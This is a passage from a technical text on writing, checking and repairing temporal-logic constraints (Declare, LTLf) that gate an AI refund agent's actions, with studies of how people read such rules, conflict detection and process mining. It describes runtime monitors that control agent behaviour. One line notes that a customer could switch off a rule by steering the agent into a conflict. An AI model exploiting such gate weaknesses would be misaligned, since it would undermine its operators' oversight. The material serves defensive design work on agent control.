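| Retail, Gemma 4 | 33 | 32 | 35 |

They conclude that the process needs a strong model. The Operations results support this, since Sonnet's rules did worse with every agent and rules by the open-weight model Qwen3.8 scored only 11, 34 and 55 per cent. The retail results do not show the same pattern. Sonnet's rules were the best of the three for one agent and close to Opus's for the other two. GPT-5.5's retail rules were the worst for Llama 3.1 and the best for Gemma 4, so the score evidently depends on both the accuracy of the rules and how well an agent handles the shield's advice.

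It is also unclear how much the loop itself contributes. Anand and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 write rules in AgentSpec's language, using either the loop or a simpler method that gave the model four or five test cases per domain as examples. Average success was practically the same with both. The loop could still help more with MENTOR's own specifications, which include obligations and guidance that the AgentSpec rules lacked.

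### Checking a rule with example traces

Anand and colleagues say that agreement on the test traces gives some evidence for a specification but does not prove that it captures every requirement. Suppose the evaluator writes two tests for R2, *refund, notify* as compliant and *refund* as a violation. The faulty version of R2, which lacks the G, gives the right verdict on both because each trace begins with the refund. A third test, *lookup, refund*, would expose the error. VLTL-Bench also supplies one satisfying and one violating trace for each formula, so a wrong formula can pass there too.

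No finite set of tests can exclude every wrong formula. If the longest test trace has 20 actions, the rule "R2 holds, or the run has more than 20 actions" gives the same verdict as R2 on every test. Such a mistake is unlikely, and an ordinary one usually shows up in a short trace. With five tools, there are only 781 traces of up to four actions, including the empty one. A program can instantly compute a formula's verdict on all of them, but it cannot compute what those verdicts should be.

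In MENTOR's loop, those labels come from a language model that is given the same manual as the translator. The main experiments used Claude Opus 5 for both roles. If the model interprets "an existing gift card" as any gift card, the translator will write a rule that accepts a stranger's card, and the evaluator will label such a refund as compliant or never test it. The formula and the labels then agree because they share a misreading. Using different models for the two roles might make this less likely, but both could still misread the same ambiguous sentence.

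Someone who knows the policy can supply an independent label, and the research on matching suggests asking her about traces rather than formulas. Her time is limited, so she should be asked only about traces on which plausible readings differ. Greenman and colleagues propose that tools use their catalogue of errors to check whether users meant what they wrote. A program could take a proposed formula, create variants by adding or removing an "always" or by swapping the two kinds of "until", and search the automata for the shortest trace that one version accepts and the other rejects. For R2 with and without its G, *lookup, refund* is such a trace. The program would then ask whether a run may end there, which a shop manager can answer without knowing any logic.

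The trace has to include enough detail to judge whether the agent's actions are acceptable. For example, the entry *refund to gift card* looks acceptable if the trace doesn't show that the card belongs to someone other than the customer.

Varying a formula cannot reveal a requirement that nobody wrote a formula for. To find such requirements, a reviewer has to start from the manual. MENTOR stores the source sentence with each rule, mainly so that the shield can quote it to the agent. A program could use the same record to list the manual's sentences that have no rule. Many of these will be background, but a person can read them much faster than the formulas.

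## Why sets of constraints are hard to read

Someone who understands R1, R2 and R3 individually can still be wrong about what they permit together. The joint automaton showed one hidden dependency, that no refund may follow a notification. The proof uses only R2 and R3. Suppose a run satisfies both and has a notification at position i and a refund at a later position j.

1. Because of the refund, R2 requires a notification at position j or later. Each position holds only one action, so this notification must be at some position k after j.
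2. The run therefore contains two notifications, one at i and one at k.
3. R3 forbids a second notification, so no such run exists.

R2 and R3 thus imply another rule, G(notify → ¬F refund), which in Declare is negative response(notify, refund). If the agent uses *notify* to tell a customer that it is looking into her complaint, it can no longer refund her, even if her claim turns out to be valid. Whoever wrote R3 probably only wanted to spare customers repeated messages.

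Hidden dependencies can also run through longer chains of rules. Blasilli, Ferro and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the understandability of declarative process discovery results using easyDeclare*, give an example with eleven constraints on booking a flight. Their description lets passengers change a booking until they check in. But five of the constraints together limit each passenger to one change:

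- *Start booking* happens at most once.
- Each *provide data* needs its own earlier *start booking*, so it also happens at most once.
- Every *provide data* has exactly one *pay*, and every *pay* has exactly one *complete booking*.
- Each *rebook flight* needs its own earlier *complete booking*, and there is only one.

The description does not include this limit, but a gate that checks all the rules together would still enforce it. Whoever approves a set of rules therefore needs to know what they imply together.

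### Reading real models aloud

Haisjackl and colleagues ran two studies in which people thought aloud while reading Declare models. The 2012 study had nine participants, all doctoral students or postdocs with at least two and a half years of process modelling experience and moderate familiarity with Declare. They had a sheet that explained the constraints. Each participant described four models based on real work: fixing software bugs, preparing lessons, working at an electronics company, and buying and renovating a flat. The models had 8 to 26 activities and 7 to 45 constraints.

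A Declare model doesn't need a starting point, but the participants looked for one and then told the process as a story. *Making Sense of Declarative Process Models* (Haisjackl, Zugal and colleagues, 2015), a separate account of the same study, quotes a participant who had "no clue where to start in this model". Another found an activity with no constraints and complained, "You are just trying to confuse me." In an open world, such an activity is always available.

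Participants mentioned a hidden dependency in five of the nine descriptions of the smallest model, but in only three of the 27 descriptions of the larger ones. This is weak evidence that they missed the dependencies they didn't mention, because the task was only to explain roughly what each process was about.

The 2013 study had 16 participants, from doctoral students to professors, and used adapted versions of the bug-fixing and electronics models. Each person read one model in its normal layout and the other flipped, so that the process began at the bottom. In the normal layout, all 16 started at the activity marked as first. In the flipped layout, nine still started there, and most of them then followed the likely order of execution. Four began in the upper left corner and read downwards, as they would a page, and three had no clear system.

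| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Name a trace that breaks the rules | 62 of 64 |
| Name the shortest permitted trace | 27 of 32 |
| Name another permitted trace | 46 of 64 |
| Say how often an activity may happen, when one constraint settles it | 32 of 32 |
| Judge a statement that involves a hidden dependency | 50 of 64 |

Inventing a trace that violates the constraints is easy because it only has to break one. A permitted trace has to satisfy all of them, and each activity added to it may require others. Of the 18 wrong answers to the request for another permitted trace, eight left out an activity that had to occur in every run, and eight more came from combinations of constraints. The participants evidently understood "at least once", since they made no mistakes when a question was about that alone, but they overlooked it when they also had to keep track of the other constraints.

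A score of 50 out of 64 on hidden dependencies overstates how well participants understood them, because guessing "true" or "false" would get about half right. When Haisjackl and colleagues asked the 16 participants for examples, only four gave exclusively correct ones, and five gave none.

Readers also inferred restrictions that did not exist. In the bug-fixing model, developers could commit their changes only once and had to test the fix immediately before committing. Two participants concluded that developers could test the fix only once. The constraints allow ten tests, as long as one comes directly before the commit. Similarly, a limit of one refund would not limit the number of identity checks.

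Experts make such mistakes too. The paper by Haisjackl and colleagues includes a small model in which A and B must never both happen, every C needs a later F, and F must happen exactly once. It describes the prefix *D, A, C* as violating the ban on A and B together, although B has not happened. The prefix still lacks the F that the other two constraints require.

All 16 participants said that combinations of constraints made the models hard to understand. Only four said the same about the meaning of any single constraint.

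### Arrows that do not mean "next"

Some of the trouble comes from Declare's diagrams, which show constraints as lines and arrows between boxes. In a workflow, an arrow from *verify* to *refund* means that the refund is the next step. In a Declare diagram, the arrow for R1 connects the same boxes in the same direction, but it means only that a refund needs an earlier verification. The agent may verify a customer and never issue a refund. Four of the nine participants in 2012 misread precedence as requiring the second activity to follow the first. If R1 meant that, the agent would have to refund every customer it verified.

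Haisjackl and colleagues explain this with the theory of mindshift learning, which holds that people learning a new notation struggle most with the parts that differ only slightly from what they already know. Other features of the diagrams fit the theory. A ring of constraints looks like a loop but doesn't necessarily describe one. A group of boxes with no link to the rest looks like a separate process or a mistake, because a workflow normally connects all its steps.

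Two arrows between the same boxes also confused readers. In the bug-fixing model, one constraint prevented anyone from running a test before writing one, and another required a newly written test to run immediately. In 2012, two people thought the first constraint was redundant, two thought it was wrong, and the other five ignored it. In 2013, nearly everyone who looked at this pair understood it, but one participant wanted to replace it with a single chain succession, which would have stopped developers from rerunning an old test without writing a new one. Five of the 16 participants misunderstood another pair in the same model, and one of them concluded that neither activity could ever happen. Haisjackl and colleagues could not determine why some pairs were so much harder than others.

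### Workflows and constraints compared

Fewer people might misread rules if the organisation drew a workflow instead. In 2009, Fahland, Luebke and colleagues, in *Declarative versus Imperative Process Modeling Languages*, argued that the better form depends on the question. They drew on research into how programmers understand code, and proposed two hypotheses:

- Workflows make *sequential* information easier to find, such as what the agent can do directly after a lookup.
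- Declarative models make *circumstantial* information easier to find, such as what must have happened for a refund to be possible.

Pichler, Weber and colleagues tested both hypotheses on students in Berlin and Innsbruck in *Imperative versus Declarative Process Modeling Languages* (2012). They prepared four processes, each as a BPMN workflow and as an equivalent declarative model, and named the activities with random letters so that the students could not rely on knowledge of the business. Each student saw two workflows and two declarative models, and answered four sequential and four circumstantial questions about each. The table shows the averages for the 27 students with complete data.

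| Questions | Form | Correct out of 4 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | workflow | 3.26 | 1.91 |
| Sequential | declarative | 2.61 | 2.21 |
| Circumstantial | workflow | 2.87 | 2.06 |
| Circumstantial | declarative | 2.44 | 2.79 |

Workflows led to more correct answers (p = 0.001) and faster ones (p = 0.002). This fits the hypothesis about sequential questions but not the one about circumstantial questions, where declarative models were expected to do better but did worse. The advantage of workflows did not depend significantly on the type of question (p = 0.45).

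The main objection is that the students already knew workflows well and had little experience with declarative models. Pichler and colleagues raise this themselves, and they found signs that students were still learning the declarative notation during the experiment. A 2013 study by Haisjackl and colleagues strengthens the objection. Participants who had read more declarative models answered more accurately (a rank correlation of 0.76), but no measure of experience with workflows had a significant effect. Skill with workflows apparently doesn't carry over to declarative models, so the students' experience would have helped them with only one of the two forms.

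Pichler and colleagues also matched the two versions of each process for size, so that size wouldn't affect the results. This makes the comparison of notations cleaner, but it leaves out the cases for which people recommend constraints, where three short rules replace a large diagram. The experiment therefore shows that students trained on workflows read them better than constraints when both versions are about the same size. It didn't test which form an experienced reviewer would understand better for highly variable work.

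Evidence from regular users is scarce. *The Analysis of a Real Life Declarative Process*, which examined a system in use at a Danish foundation, notes that research on the question has typically relied on lab experiments and workshops with practitioners.

Besides reading the rules, people have to change them when the business changes. Silva, de Oliveira and colleagues (2014), in *Declarative Versus Imperative Business Process Languages*, had students model the process of a real software company and then adapt it to unexpected situations. They found no significant difference in effort between declarative and imperative models. Both took more work as the scenario grew, and students with declarative models often reported trouble coping with the growing number of rules.

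### Changing how the rules look

Plain text should help if misleading arrows were the main problem. In *Investigating Differences between Graphical and Textual Declarative Process Models*, Haisjackl and Zugal (2015) gave nine students one model as a diagram and another as text. The text had a list of activities, a list of constraints, and an index of the constraints on each activity.

Students took longer with the text, at 37 minutes instead of 28 for one model and 24 instead of 15 for the other. They also rated it as more effortful for both models. Haisjackl and Zugal attribute the extra effort to split attention, because students had to remember part of one list while searching another. Overall, 79 per cent of answers were correct with diagrams and 74 per cent with text, but for one of the models the text did better, by 82 to 77 per cent. On pairs of constraints, where the arrows should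 have caused the most trouble, students got 67 per cent right with either form. More than half of the 55 errors came from the setup, unclear definitions or a lack of training, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence. The longer times are still a warning for agent developers, who usually write their rules as lists of text or code.

Blasilli and colleagues kept the diagrams but redesigned the symbols. They interviewed experts about the weaknesses of Declare's notation and developed a new one, easyDeclare, based on nine established principles for visual languages, such as the principle that a symbol's appearance should suggest its meaning. In their experiments, people did complex tasks faster and more accurately with easyDeclare than with the original notation, and found it easier to use. Better symbols can keep a reader from confusing precedence with "next", but they don't remove a dependency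 such as the one between R2 and R3, which follows from what the rules mean.

Another approach is to divide a large model into sub-processes. In *Expressiveness and Understandability Considerations of Hierarchy in Declarative Business Process Models*, Zugal, Soffer and colleagues (2015) predict that hiding details leaves the reader with less to consider, but that a question about several sub-processes forces her to switch between them and combine what she finds. Their example is the process of writing a scientific paper. Reading reviews, drafting a response and revising the text become one sub-process, *revise paper*, and a single constraint that it may not follow acceptance replaces three separate ones.

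The 2012 study offers some support for this. Participants failed to mention 27 of 294 activities in undivided models, but only 5 of 331 in models with sub-processes. But in both kinds of model they left out about 44 per cent of the constraints on how often activities occur, so dividing the models helped them notice activities but not these constraints.

Some sets of rules cannot be divided this way. A sub-process runs in isolation, so no constraint may link just one of its activities to an activity outside it. R1 links *refund*, but not *notify*, to *verify*, so the organisation cannot put *refund* and *notify* into a sub-process without changing the policy, even though they seem to belong together. If it applied R1 to the whole sub-process, the agent would have to verify a customer before sending her any notification.

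### Letting software find the dependencies

Computers are good at working out what many constraints imply together, which is the step people find hardest. The simplest way to use this ability is to store test cases alongside the rules, each consisting of an example run and its expected verdict. Suppose the refund policy starts with only R1 and R2, and the organisation stores *verify, notify, refund, notify* as a run that must remain possible, because the agent should be able to acknowledge a complaint before paying. If somebody later adds R3, the test fails at once, revealing the new rule's side effect.

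Haisjackl and colleagues summarise two experiments in which people modified declarative models with and without test cases. In the original experiment, test cases reduced mental effort and raised confidence but did not improve accuracy. In the replication, they also improved accuracy. However, test cases do not reveal a hidden dependency that affects none of the stored tests.

A simulator lets the reader try out runs without writing them down first. Abbad Andaloussi (2021) studied such tools for Dynamic Condition Response (DCR) graphs, another declarative language, in *A Framework for Enhancing the Modeling and Comprehension of Declarative Process Models*. The DCR platform combines a diagram editor with a simulator and an annotator that links passages in a written process description to parts of the model. With a simulator for the refund rules, a manager could click *verify* and *notify*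 and see that *refund* was no longer available. The simulator would have to check the rules together, because otherwise it would make the manager more confident in a false belief.

Software can also search for hidden dependencies and display them. De Smedt's doctoral thesis, *Studies on Declarative Process Modeling and Its Relation to Procedural Techniques* (2016), proposed adding them to the diagram as an extra layer of annotations. *Discovering hidden dependencies in constraint-based declarative process models for improving understandability* (De Smedt, De Weerdt and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which these annotations lowered the mental effort novices needed to understand a model. Lower effort tends to go with fewer mistakes, though it doesn't guarantee them. Across the 16 questions in the 2013 study, those that took more effort tended to have fewer correct answers (a rank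 correlation of −0.63).

For a small set of rules, the automata are enough to find every hidden dependency. A program takes each combination of states that a run can reach and from which it can still end properly, and tries every action. For R1 to R3 there are five such combinations, before merging equivalent ones, and five tools, which makes 25 cases:

- In 20 cases, the run can still end properly after the action.
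- In four cases, the action permanently violates R1 or R3 by itself.
- In one case, a refund after both a verification and a notification, no single rule is permanently violated, but no permitted ending remains.

The last case is the hidden dependency. A program can show a reviewer this case and the shortest run that leads to it, which is *verify, notify, refund*. With many rules, the joint automaton can be too large for a program to do this.

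The result is useful to the agent as well as the reviewer. If a gate blocks a refund and cites only R3, the message is confusing because R3 is about notifications. Citing only R2 is no better, because the agent could reasonably reply that it will notify the customer afterwards. A useful message has to cite both rules and explain that the refund would need a later notification, but the agent has already sent the only one allowed. A language model could write such explanations, provided that a program first checks their accuracy against the automaton.

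## When constraints conflict

A hidden dependency may only narrow an agent's choices, but some sets of rules leave the agent with no compliant way to do its job. Suppose the shop's security team worries that messages could leak personal data once the agent has confirmed a customer's identity. The team adds a fourth rule:

- **R4**, negative response(verify, notify): once a verification has happened, no notification may follow. The formula is G(verify → ¬F notify).

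Any two of R1, R2 and R4 still allow a refund:

| Rules in force | A permitted run with a refund |
|---|---|
| R1 and R2 | verify, refund, notify |
| R1 and R4 | verify, refund |
| R2 and R4 | refund, notify |

Together, R1, R2 and R4 make *refund* a dead action, meaning that no permitted trace contains it. R1 requires a verification before the refund, R2 requires a notification after it, and R4 forbids that notification. The agent can still verify customers, look up orders and escalate cases. If the shop also adds existence(refund), which requires a refund in every run, no trace satisfies all the rules, so the set is unsatisfiable.

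Rules can also conflict even when every action is possible in some run. The agent may reach a point where every continuation breaks at least one rule, or two rules may conflict only for certain data.

| Conflict | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| No trace satisfies the rules | R1, R2, R4 and existence(refund) | one satisfiability test |
| An action is dead | *refund* under R1, R2 and R4 | one satisfiability test per action |
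| A run reaches a dead end | R2 and R3 after *verify, notify, refund* | joint automaton |
| Rules collide only for certain data | two medical guidelines, if a test is positive | joint automaton with conditions on data |

### Testing the rules in advance

A satisfiability test determines whether any trace satisfies a set of rules. R1 to R4 pass it even though together they make the refund impossible, because the empty trace satisfies all four. Of the nine Declare templates introduced earlier, only existence(a) rules out the empty trace, so any set built from the other eight passes.

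A program can find dead actions by taking each action *a* in turn, adding existence(a) to the rules, and repeating the test. For R1 to R4 this takes five tests, and only the one for *refund* fails.

These tests do not detect the dead ends an agent can reach during a run. R1 to R3 pass every test, since *verify, lookup, refund, notify, escalate* is a permitted trace that contains every action. But an agent that notifies a customer before refunding her still gets stuck.

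The satisfiability test is PSPACE-complete for LTLf, a known result that *Enumerating Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of LTLf formulas* (Ielo, Mazzotta and colleagues, 2024) restates. A program can do the test in memory that grows polynomially with the length of the formula, but every known algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. The best general guarantee is that a satisfiable formula with n subformulas has a satisfying trace of at most 2^n positions. *Measuring Inconsistency in Declarative Process Specifications* (Corea, Grant and Thimm, 2022) shows that the problem becomes NP-complete if the length of the trace is fixed in advance, which means that a proposed trace is easy to check but finding one can still be hard.

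Many sets of Declare rules are much easier to test. For the templates in R1 to R4, only the first and last occurrences of each action matter:

- precedence(a, b): if b happens, so does a, and first(a) < first(b).
- response(a, b): if a happens, so does b, and last(a) < last(b).
- at most one(a): if a happens, first(a) = last(a).
- negative response(a, b): if both happen, last(b) < first(a).

To test whether *refund* is dead, a program starts with *refund* and adds every action that it makes necessary, here *verify* and *notify*. It then collects the inequalities:

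first(verify) < first(refund) ≤ last(refund) < last(notify) < first(verify)

The chain of inequalities puts the first verification before itself, so no permitted trace contains a refund. If the inequalities contain no such cycle, the program can get a permitted trace by ordering the first and last occurrences to satisfy them. The work grows roughly in proportion to the number of rules. This shortcut does not work for chain response, which concerns neighbouring positions, or for rules with alternatives, such as "notify or escalate", where a program may have to try many combinations.

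### Finding the rules responsible

If a set of forty rules fails the test, the developer needs to know which of them clash. An unsatisfiable core is a subset of the rules that cannot all be satisfied together, and it is minimal if removing any one rule makes the rest of the core satisfiable.

The simplest way to find a minimal core is to leave out one rule at a time and repeat the test. If the remaining rules are still unsatisfiable, the rule stays out. Otherwise it goes back in. For R1 to R4 and existence(refund), only R3 stays out, so the core is R1, R2, R4 and existence(refund). R1, R2 and R4 together make the refund dead.

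Some faster methods return cores with unnecessary rules. Roveri and colleagues adapted four algorithms to LTLf, and the fastest one returned the smallest core in only about half of the cases.

A set can also contain several minimal cores, sometimes exponentially many, and repairing one may leave the others in place. Ielo and colleagues built a program that lists them all:

1. It sets a maximum trace length k, starting at 1.
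2. A solver looks for minimal groups of rules that no trace of length up to k satisfies.
3. A second solver checks each group without the length limit. If the group is unsatisfiable, it is a minimal core. If a longer trace satisfies it, the program raises k to the length of that trace and returns to the second step.
4. The program stops once every group it finds at the current k is a core.

For the refund rules, R1 and existence(refund) form such a group at k = 1, because a verification must come before the refund. The trace *verify, refund* satisfies both, so k rises to 2. The only such group is then R1, R2 and existence(refund). The trace *verify, refund, notify* satisfies all three, so k rises to 3. At k = 3 the solver finds the group made up of these three rules and R4. No trace of any length satisfies all four, so the program reports them as the core.

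Ielo and colleagues tested the program on 2,079 unsatisfiable formulas, with a limit of five minutes for each. Finding a single minimal core usually took less than a second. The program listed every core for 1,273 of the formulas, about 500 more than a general-purpose tool could handle. In one family of random formulas, it ran out of time on 283, after finding about 1.6 million cores across them. That is too many to read, but the program reports each core as soon as it confirms it, so a developer can start with the first few. The formulas were benchmarks for logic solvers, so these times are only a rough guide for agent policies.

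### Dead ends during a run

Suppose the shop drops R4 and existence(refund) again. Under R1 to R3, an agent that has done *verify, notify, refund* can no longer satisfy all three rules because of the hidden dependency between R2 and R3, although neither rule is permanently violated by itself.

Maggi, Westergaard and colleagues (2011), in *Runtime Verification of LTL-Based Declarative Process Models*, define a conflicting set to describe this situation. After a given prefix, a set of rules is conflicting if

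- no continuation satisfies all of them,
- none of them is permanently violated by itself, and
- removing any one of them leaves rules that some continuation satisfies.

Here the conflicting set is {R2, R3}. Maggi and colleagues give an example from ship monitoring. A vessel may travel under engine or under sail, but never both, and a vessel that moors must use its engine at some point. If a vessel moors and then sets sail, the two rules conflict. Separate automata register a permanent violation only when the vessel starts its engine or the trace ends, whereas the joint automaton registers one as soon as the vessel sets sail.

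The delay matters more when the agent can spend money. A gate that checks R1, R2 and R4 separately lets the agent refund a verified customer, then blocks every notification. A gate that uses the joint automaton blocks the refund. This protects the money, but no customer can get a refund until the shop repairs its rules.

To show which rules conflict, Maggi and colleagues store the status of every rule in each state of the joint automaton. The number of conflicting sets can grow exponentially with the number of rules, although their first experiments never involved more than a few unsettled rules at a time. They then use the conflicting sets to derive recovery sets, the minimal sets of rules whose removal ends the conflict. Suppose R1 to R4 are all in force and an agent with no joint check has done *notify, verify, refund*. R2 now requires a notification that both R3 and R4 forbid, so the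 conflicting sets are {R2, R3} and {R2, R4}, and the recovery sets are {R2} and {R3, R4}.

### Conflicts that depend on data

*Monitoring Hybrid Process Specifications with Conflict Management* (Alman, Maggi and colleagues, 2021) describes a patient with two conditions, each with its own guideline drawn as a diagram. The peptic ulcer guideline prescribes the antibiotic amoxicillin if a bacterial test is positive and a different treatment if it is negative. The blood clot guideline offers three treatments, including the anticoagulant warfarin. A separate constraint forbids giving both drugs, because amoxicillin strengthens the effect of warfarin and raises the risk of bleeding. The three specifications conflict only if the test is positive and the doctor has chosen warfarin.

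Quantities such as doses or amounts of money can take infinitely many values, so an automaton cannot have a separate transition for each. Alman and colleagues allow only conditions that compare a value with a fixed number, and they divide the number line at those numbers. If the only fixed number is 100 euros, there are three ranges: below 100, exactly 100 and above 100. The automaton can then treat refunds in different ranges as different actions. With m fixed numbers there are 2m + 1 ranges, so the automaton stays finite. This method cannot handle the rule that a refund must not exceed the order's total, because both amounts vary.

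### How inconsistent a set of rules is

A team that finds many conflicts must decide which to repair first. Existing measures count either the minimal cores, the rules that appear in at least one core, or the fewest rules the team would have to remove to resolve the conflicts. Corea and colleagues object that these measures ignore time. For example, X a and X ¬a contradict each other at one position, while G a and G ¬a contradict each other at every later position as well, but both pairs get the same scores.

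Corea and colleagues add a third truth value, "both", which an action can have at a given position. A formula is satisfied if its value is "true" or "both". One of their measures is the smallest number of positions at which some action must be "both". The other counts each affected action at each position separately. On a trace with m positions after the first, the pair with X scores 1 and the pair with G scores m.

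The unsatisfiable refund rules score 1 on both measures because giving a single notification after the refund the value "both" satisfies R2 and R4 at once. A pair of rules where one requires at least a hundred notifications and the other allows at most one would score much higher.

This ranking is a poor guide to harm. A hundred surplus messages are a nuisance, but a contradiction at a single position can involve a payment that the shop cannot recover. The scores are also zero for every satisfiable set, so without existence(refund), R1 to R4 count as consistent even though refunds are impossible.

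Corea and colleagues leave open how to compare a set of rules that contradicts itself at the very next step with one that does so at some unknown later step. Both sets score 1. The first conflict is more urgent, but a process might recover from it by skipping that step. The second gives more time but is harder to avoid.

### Deleting or weakening rules

Corea and colleagues note that existing repair methods mainly try to delete as few rules as possible. Deleting any one rule in the core makes the refund rules satisfiable, so this criterion ranks them equally, but the consequences differ a lot. Without R1, the agent can pay strangers, and without R2, customers receive unexplained payments. Deleting R4 brings back the security risk, and deleting existence(refund) leaves *refund* dead.

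Weakening a rule can preserve more of its purpose. A program might replace R4 with the milder rule that no notification may come directly after a verification, G(verify → N ¬notify). This permits *verify, refund, notify*, so the conflict disappears. However, the agent still sends a message after the identity check, which the security team wanted to prevent. Somebody who knows the reason for R4 might instead weaken R2 so that an escalation also fulfils it, as in the example of the failing messaging service. The agent could then verify, refund and escalate, and a colleague would inform the customer through a secure channel.

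Deleting constraints automatically is especially risky during a run. If a gate dropped R3 whenever it conflicted with R2, a customer could disable R3 by getting the agent to send a message before the refund. Such repairs belong before deployment, when somebody can review them.

### Choosing which rule to break

If an agent is already stuck, a person can decide which constraint to break. In the medical example, Alman and colleagues would alert the doctors to three options: skip the amoxicillin, use another anticoagulant, or give both drugs despite the warning. A refund agent that has done *verify, notify, refund* could pause and ask a colleague whether to send a second message. Pausing breaks neither R2 nor R3, because the run has not ended, and the colleague would probably decide that two messages are better than an unexplained payment.

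An organisation can also state its preferences in advance by giving each rule a violation cost. For every state of the joint automaton, Alman and colleagues compute two numbers:

- the *current cost*, which is the sum of the costs of all rules that the trace so far does not satisfy
- the *best cost*, which is the lowest current cost in any state that the run can still reach.

A program computes the best cost of each state by starting with its current cost and repeatedly lowering it to the smallest value among the next states, until nothing changes. The monitor then recommends actions that lead towards the best cost.

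Suppose breaking R2 costs 5 and breaking R3 costs 1. After *verify, notify, refund*, the current cost is 5 because the customer has not been told about the refund. A second notification satisfies R2 but breaks R3, so the best cost is 1 and the monitor recommends notifying her. If existence(refund) is also in force with a cost of 10, the monitor would recommend the refund after *verify, notify*, because refunding her and notifying her again costs 1, compared with 10 for never refunding her.

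One flaw of these costs for agents is that a rule adds its cost only once, however often the agent breaks it. After the second notification, further ones add no cost. The hip-fracture planner by Wittlinger and colleagues avoids this by resetting a broken rule and adding a cost for every reset. In the medical case, Alman and colleagues assign the highest cost to combining the two drugs and the lowest to changing the anticoagulant, so their monitor would recommend an alternative such as heparin. They present no measurements of how well such recommendations work.

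In their work on monitoring, De Giacomo and colleagues give one rule priority over another without using numbers. They express "φ has priority over ψ" as a metaconstraint, meaning a rule about other rules, which requires φ to hold if φ and ψ can no longer both be satisfied. In their ticket-booking example, if the rule that a customer may not both cancel and collect a ticket has priority, a customer who has paid and then cancelled must not collect the ticket.

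De Giacomo and colleagues use the joint violation as the condition for applying the priority, because it is permanent. A conflict ends, by definition, as soon as one of the rules is permanently violated by itself. If the priority applied only while the two rules were in conflict, the customer could escape it by breaking the preferred rule.

A priority has to replace the original rules that a gate enforces. If R2 has priority over R3 but the gate still enforces R3 as before, the gate blocks the second notification and the agent remains stuck.

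### Rules for what happens after a violation

Some violations happen despite precautions, for instance because a colleague issues a refund by hand. A compensation rule states what must happen next. In an example from De Giacomo and colleagues, a customer who cancels a booking but also collects the ticket must then return it. Under the simplest formula, "if φ is permanently violated, ψ must hold", an action before the violation can satisfy ψ. They therefore also define a reactive version, in which ψ must hold from some point after the violation.

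A shop could require an escalation after every run-time breach of R1. The reactive rule is

R1 ∨ ((¬verify) U (refund ∧ X F escalate))

Either R1 holds, or an unverified refund happens and an escalation follows it. The trace *escalate, refund* does not comply because the escalation comes first, although it would satisfy the simpler version. An agent stuck between R2 and R3 could have a similar duty to hand the case to a colleague, since no rule forbids *escalate*.

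The monitor also needs a way to treat the broken rule for the rest of the run, for example when an agent sends four notifications and R3 allows one. Maggi, Montali and colleagues propose three strategies in *Monitoring Business Constraints with Linear Temporal Logic*.

| Strategy | What the monitor does after a violation | Violations it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | stops checking the rule | 1 |
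| Reset | returns the rule's automaton to its start state | 2 |
| Skip | returns the automaton to its state before the violation | 3 |

Maggi and colleagues consider none of these best in general. For a gate, ignoring the rule is the most dangerous, because a single unverified refund would switch off R1 for the rest of the run. Skipping is closest to what a gate does when it refuses a call and removes it from the prefix, except that a skipped action has already happened.

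### Contradictions inside a workflow

Drawn workflows can also contain conflicts. A box that no path reaches corresponds to a dead action, and a deadlock corresponds to a dead end during a run. For example, if a developer draws a choice between *lookup* and *escalate* after *verify*, but makes *refund* wait for both, the workflow deadlocks because the agent does only one of them.

Data can also cause deadlocks, a possibility that Alman and colleagues build into their automata. If one branch handles refunds below 100 euros and the other handles refunds above 100 euros, neither can handle a refund of exactly 100 euros. This mistake is easier to locate than a conflict between constraints because the run stops at a particular box. But the agent also has fewer options, since in a workflow it can escalate only if somebody drew an arrow for that, whereas with constraints it usually still can.

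A program such as the one by Xavier and colleagues can find many structural faults in a workflow before the first run, but a conflict that the designer has already settled is harder to notice. No workflow that includes a refund can satisfy R1, R2 and R4 together. A designer might draw the familiar sequence *verify, lookup, refund, notify*, which has no deadlock and no unreachable step. Every run completes but breaks R4, and the diagram does not show that the security team asked for that rule.

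## What process mining shows about declarative models in use

Process mining is the study of recorded traces, called event logs. Analysts use it to derive a process model from a log, or to compare a log with a model written by hand. They have done both with Declare since about 2011, often on logs from hospitals, banks and public offices. An organisation with thousands of logged agent runs could likewise try to derive its constraints from the log instead of writing them.

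### Mining a small log

Maggi, Mooij and van der Aalst proposed the first automated method for finding Declare rules in a log in 2011. A program fills each Declare template with every combination of activities in the log, checks the resulting rules against the traces, and keeps those with enough support, meaning the share of traces in which a rule holds. Analysts often set the minimum support below 100 per cent, because otherwise a single recording error could eliminate a correct rule.

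Suppose the log contains ten runs of the refund agent:

| Trace | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| verify, lookup, refund, notify | 6 | the usual case |
| verify, lookup, escalate | 2 | a sensible escalation |
| lookup, verify, refund, notify | 1 | the agent fetched the order before it knew who was asking |
| verify, lookup, refund | 1 | the agent never told the customer about the refund |

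With five tools, the nine templates introduced earlier produce 125 candidate rules. Response(refund, notify), for example, holds in nine of the ten runs, so its support is 90 per cent. The mined model depends heavily on the minimum:

| Minimum support | Rules kept | Different traces permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55 | 1 |
| 90% | 35 | 3 |
| 100% | 27 | 8 |

With minimum support of 80 per cent, the only permitted trace is *verify, lookup, refund, notify*, so the program has rebuilt the rigid workflow and *escalate* is a dead action. At 100 per cent, the rules permit everything in the log, including the early lookup and the missing notification. A minimum of 90 per cent permits the escalation and excludes both faults, but only because each fault was rarer than escalation. Support measures how common a behaviour is, not whether it is acceptable, so if the agent had escalated once and skipped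 the notification twice, the same minimum would have forbidden the escalation and permitted the missing notification.

### Thousands of rules, most of them redundant

Real logs produce far more rules. In *A Knowledge-Based Integrated Approach for Discovering and Repairing Declare Maps* (2013), Maggi, Bose and van der Aalst mined four logs at three levels of minimum support. They counted a trace as support for a rule only if the rule applied to something in it.

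| Log | Cases | Different activities | Rules at 60% | Rules at 80% | Rules at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,104 | 12 | 515 | 439 | 174 |
| B | 221 | 37 | 2,647 | 2,248 | 1,767 |
| C | 223 | 74 | 13,625 | 8,885 | 453 |
| D | 289 | 152 | 9,570 | 7,178 | 195 |

Log D records the treatment of bladder cancer patients at a Dutch academic hospital. Mining it at 60 per cent support produced about 33 rules per patient. In *Enhancing Declare Maps Based on Event Correlations*, Bose, Maggi and van der Aalst write that early attempts to mine Declare models produced cluttered diagrams with misleading constraints.

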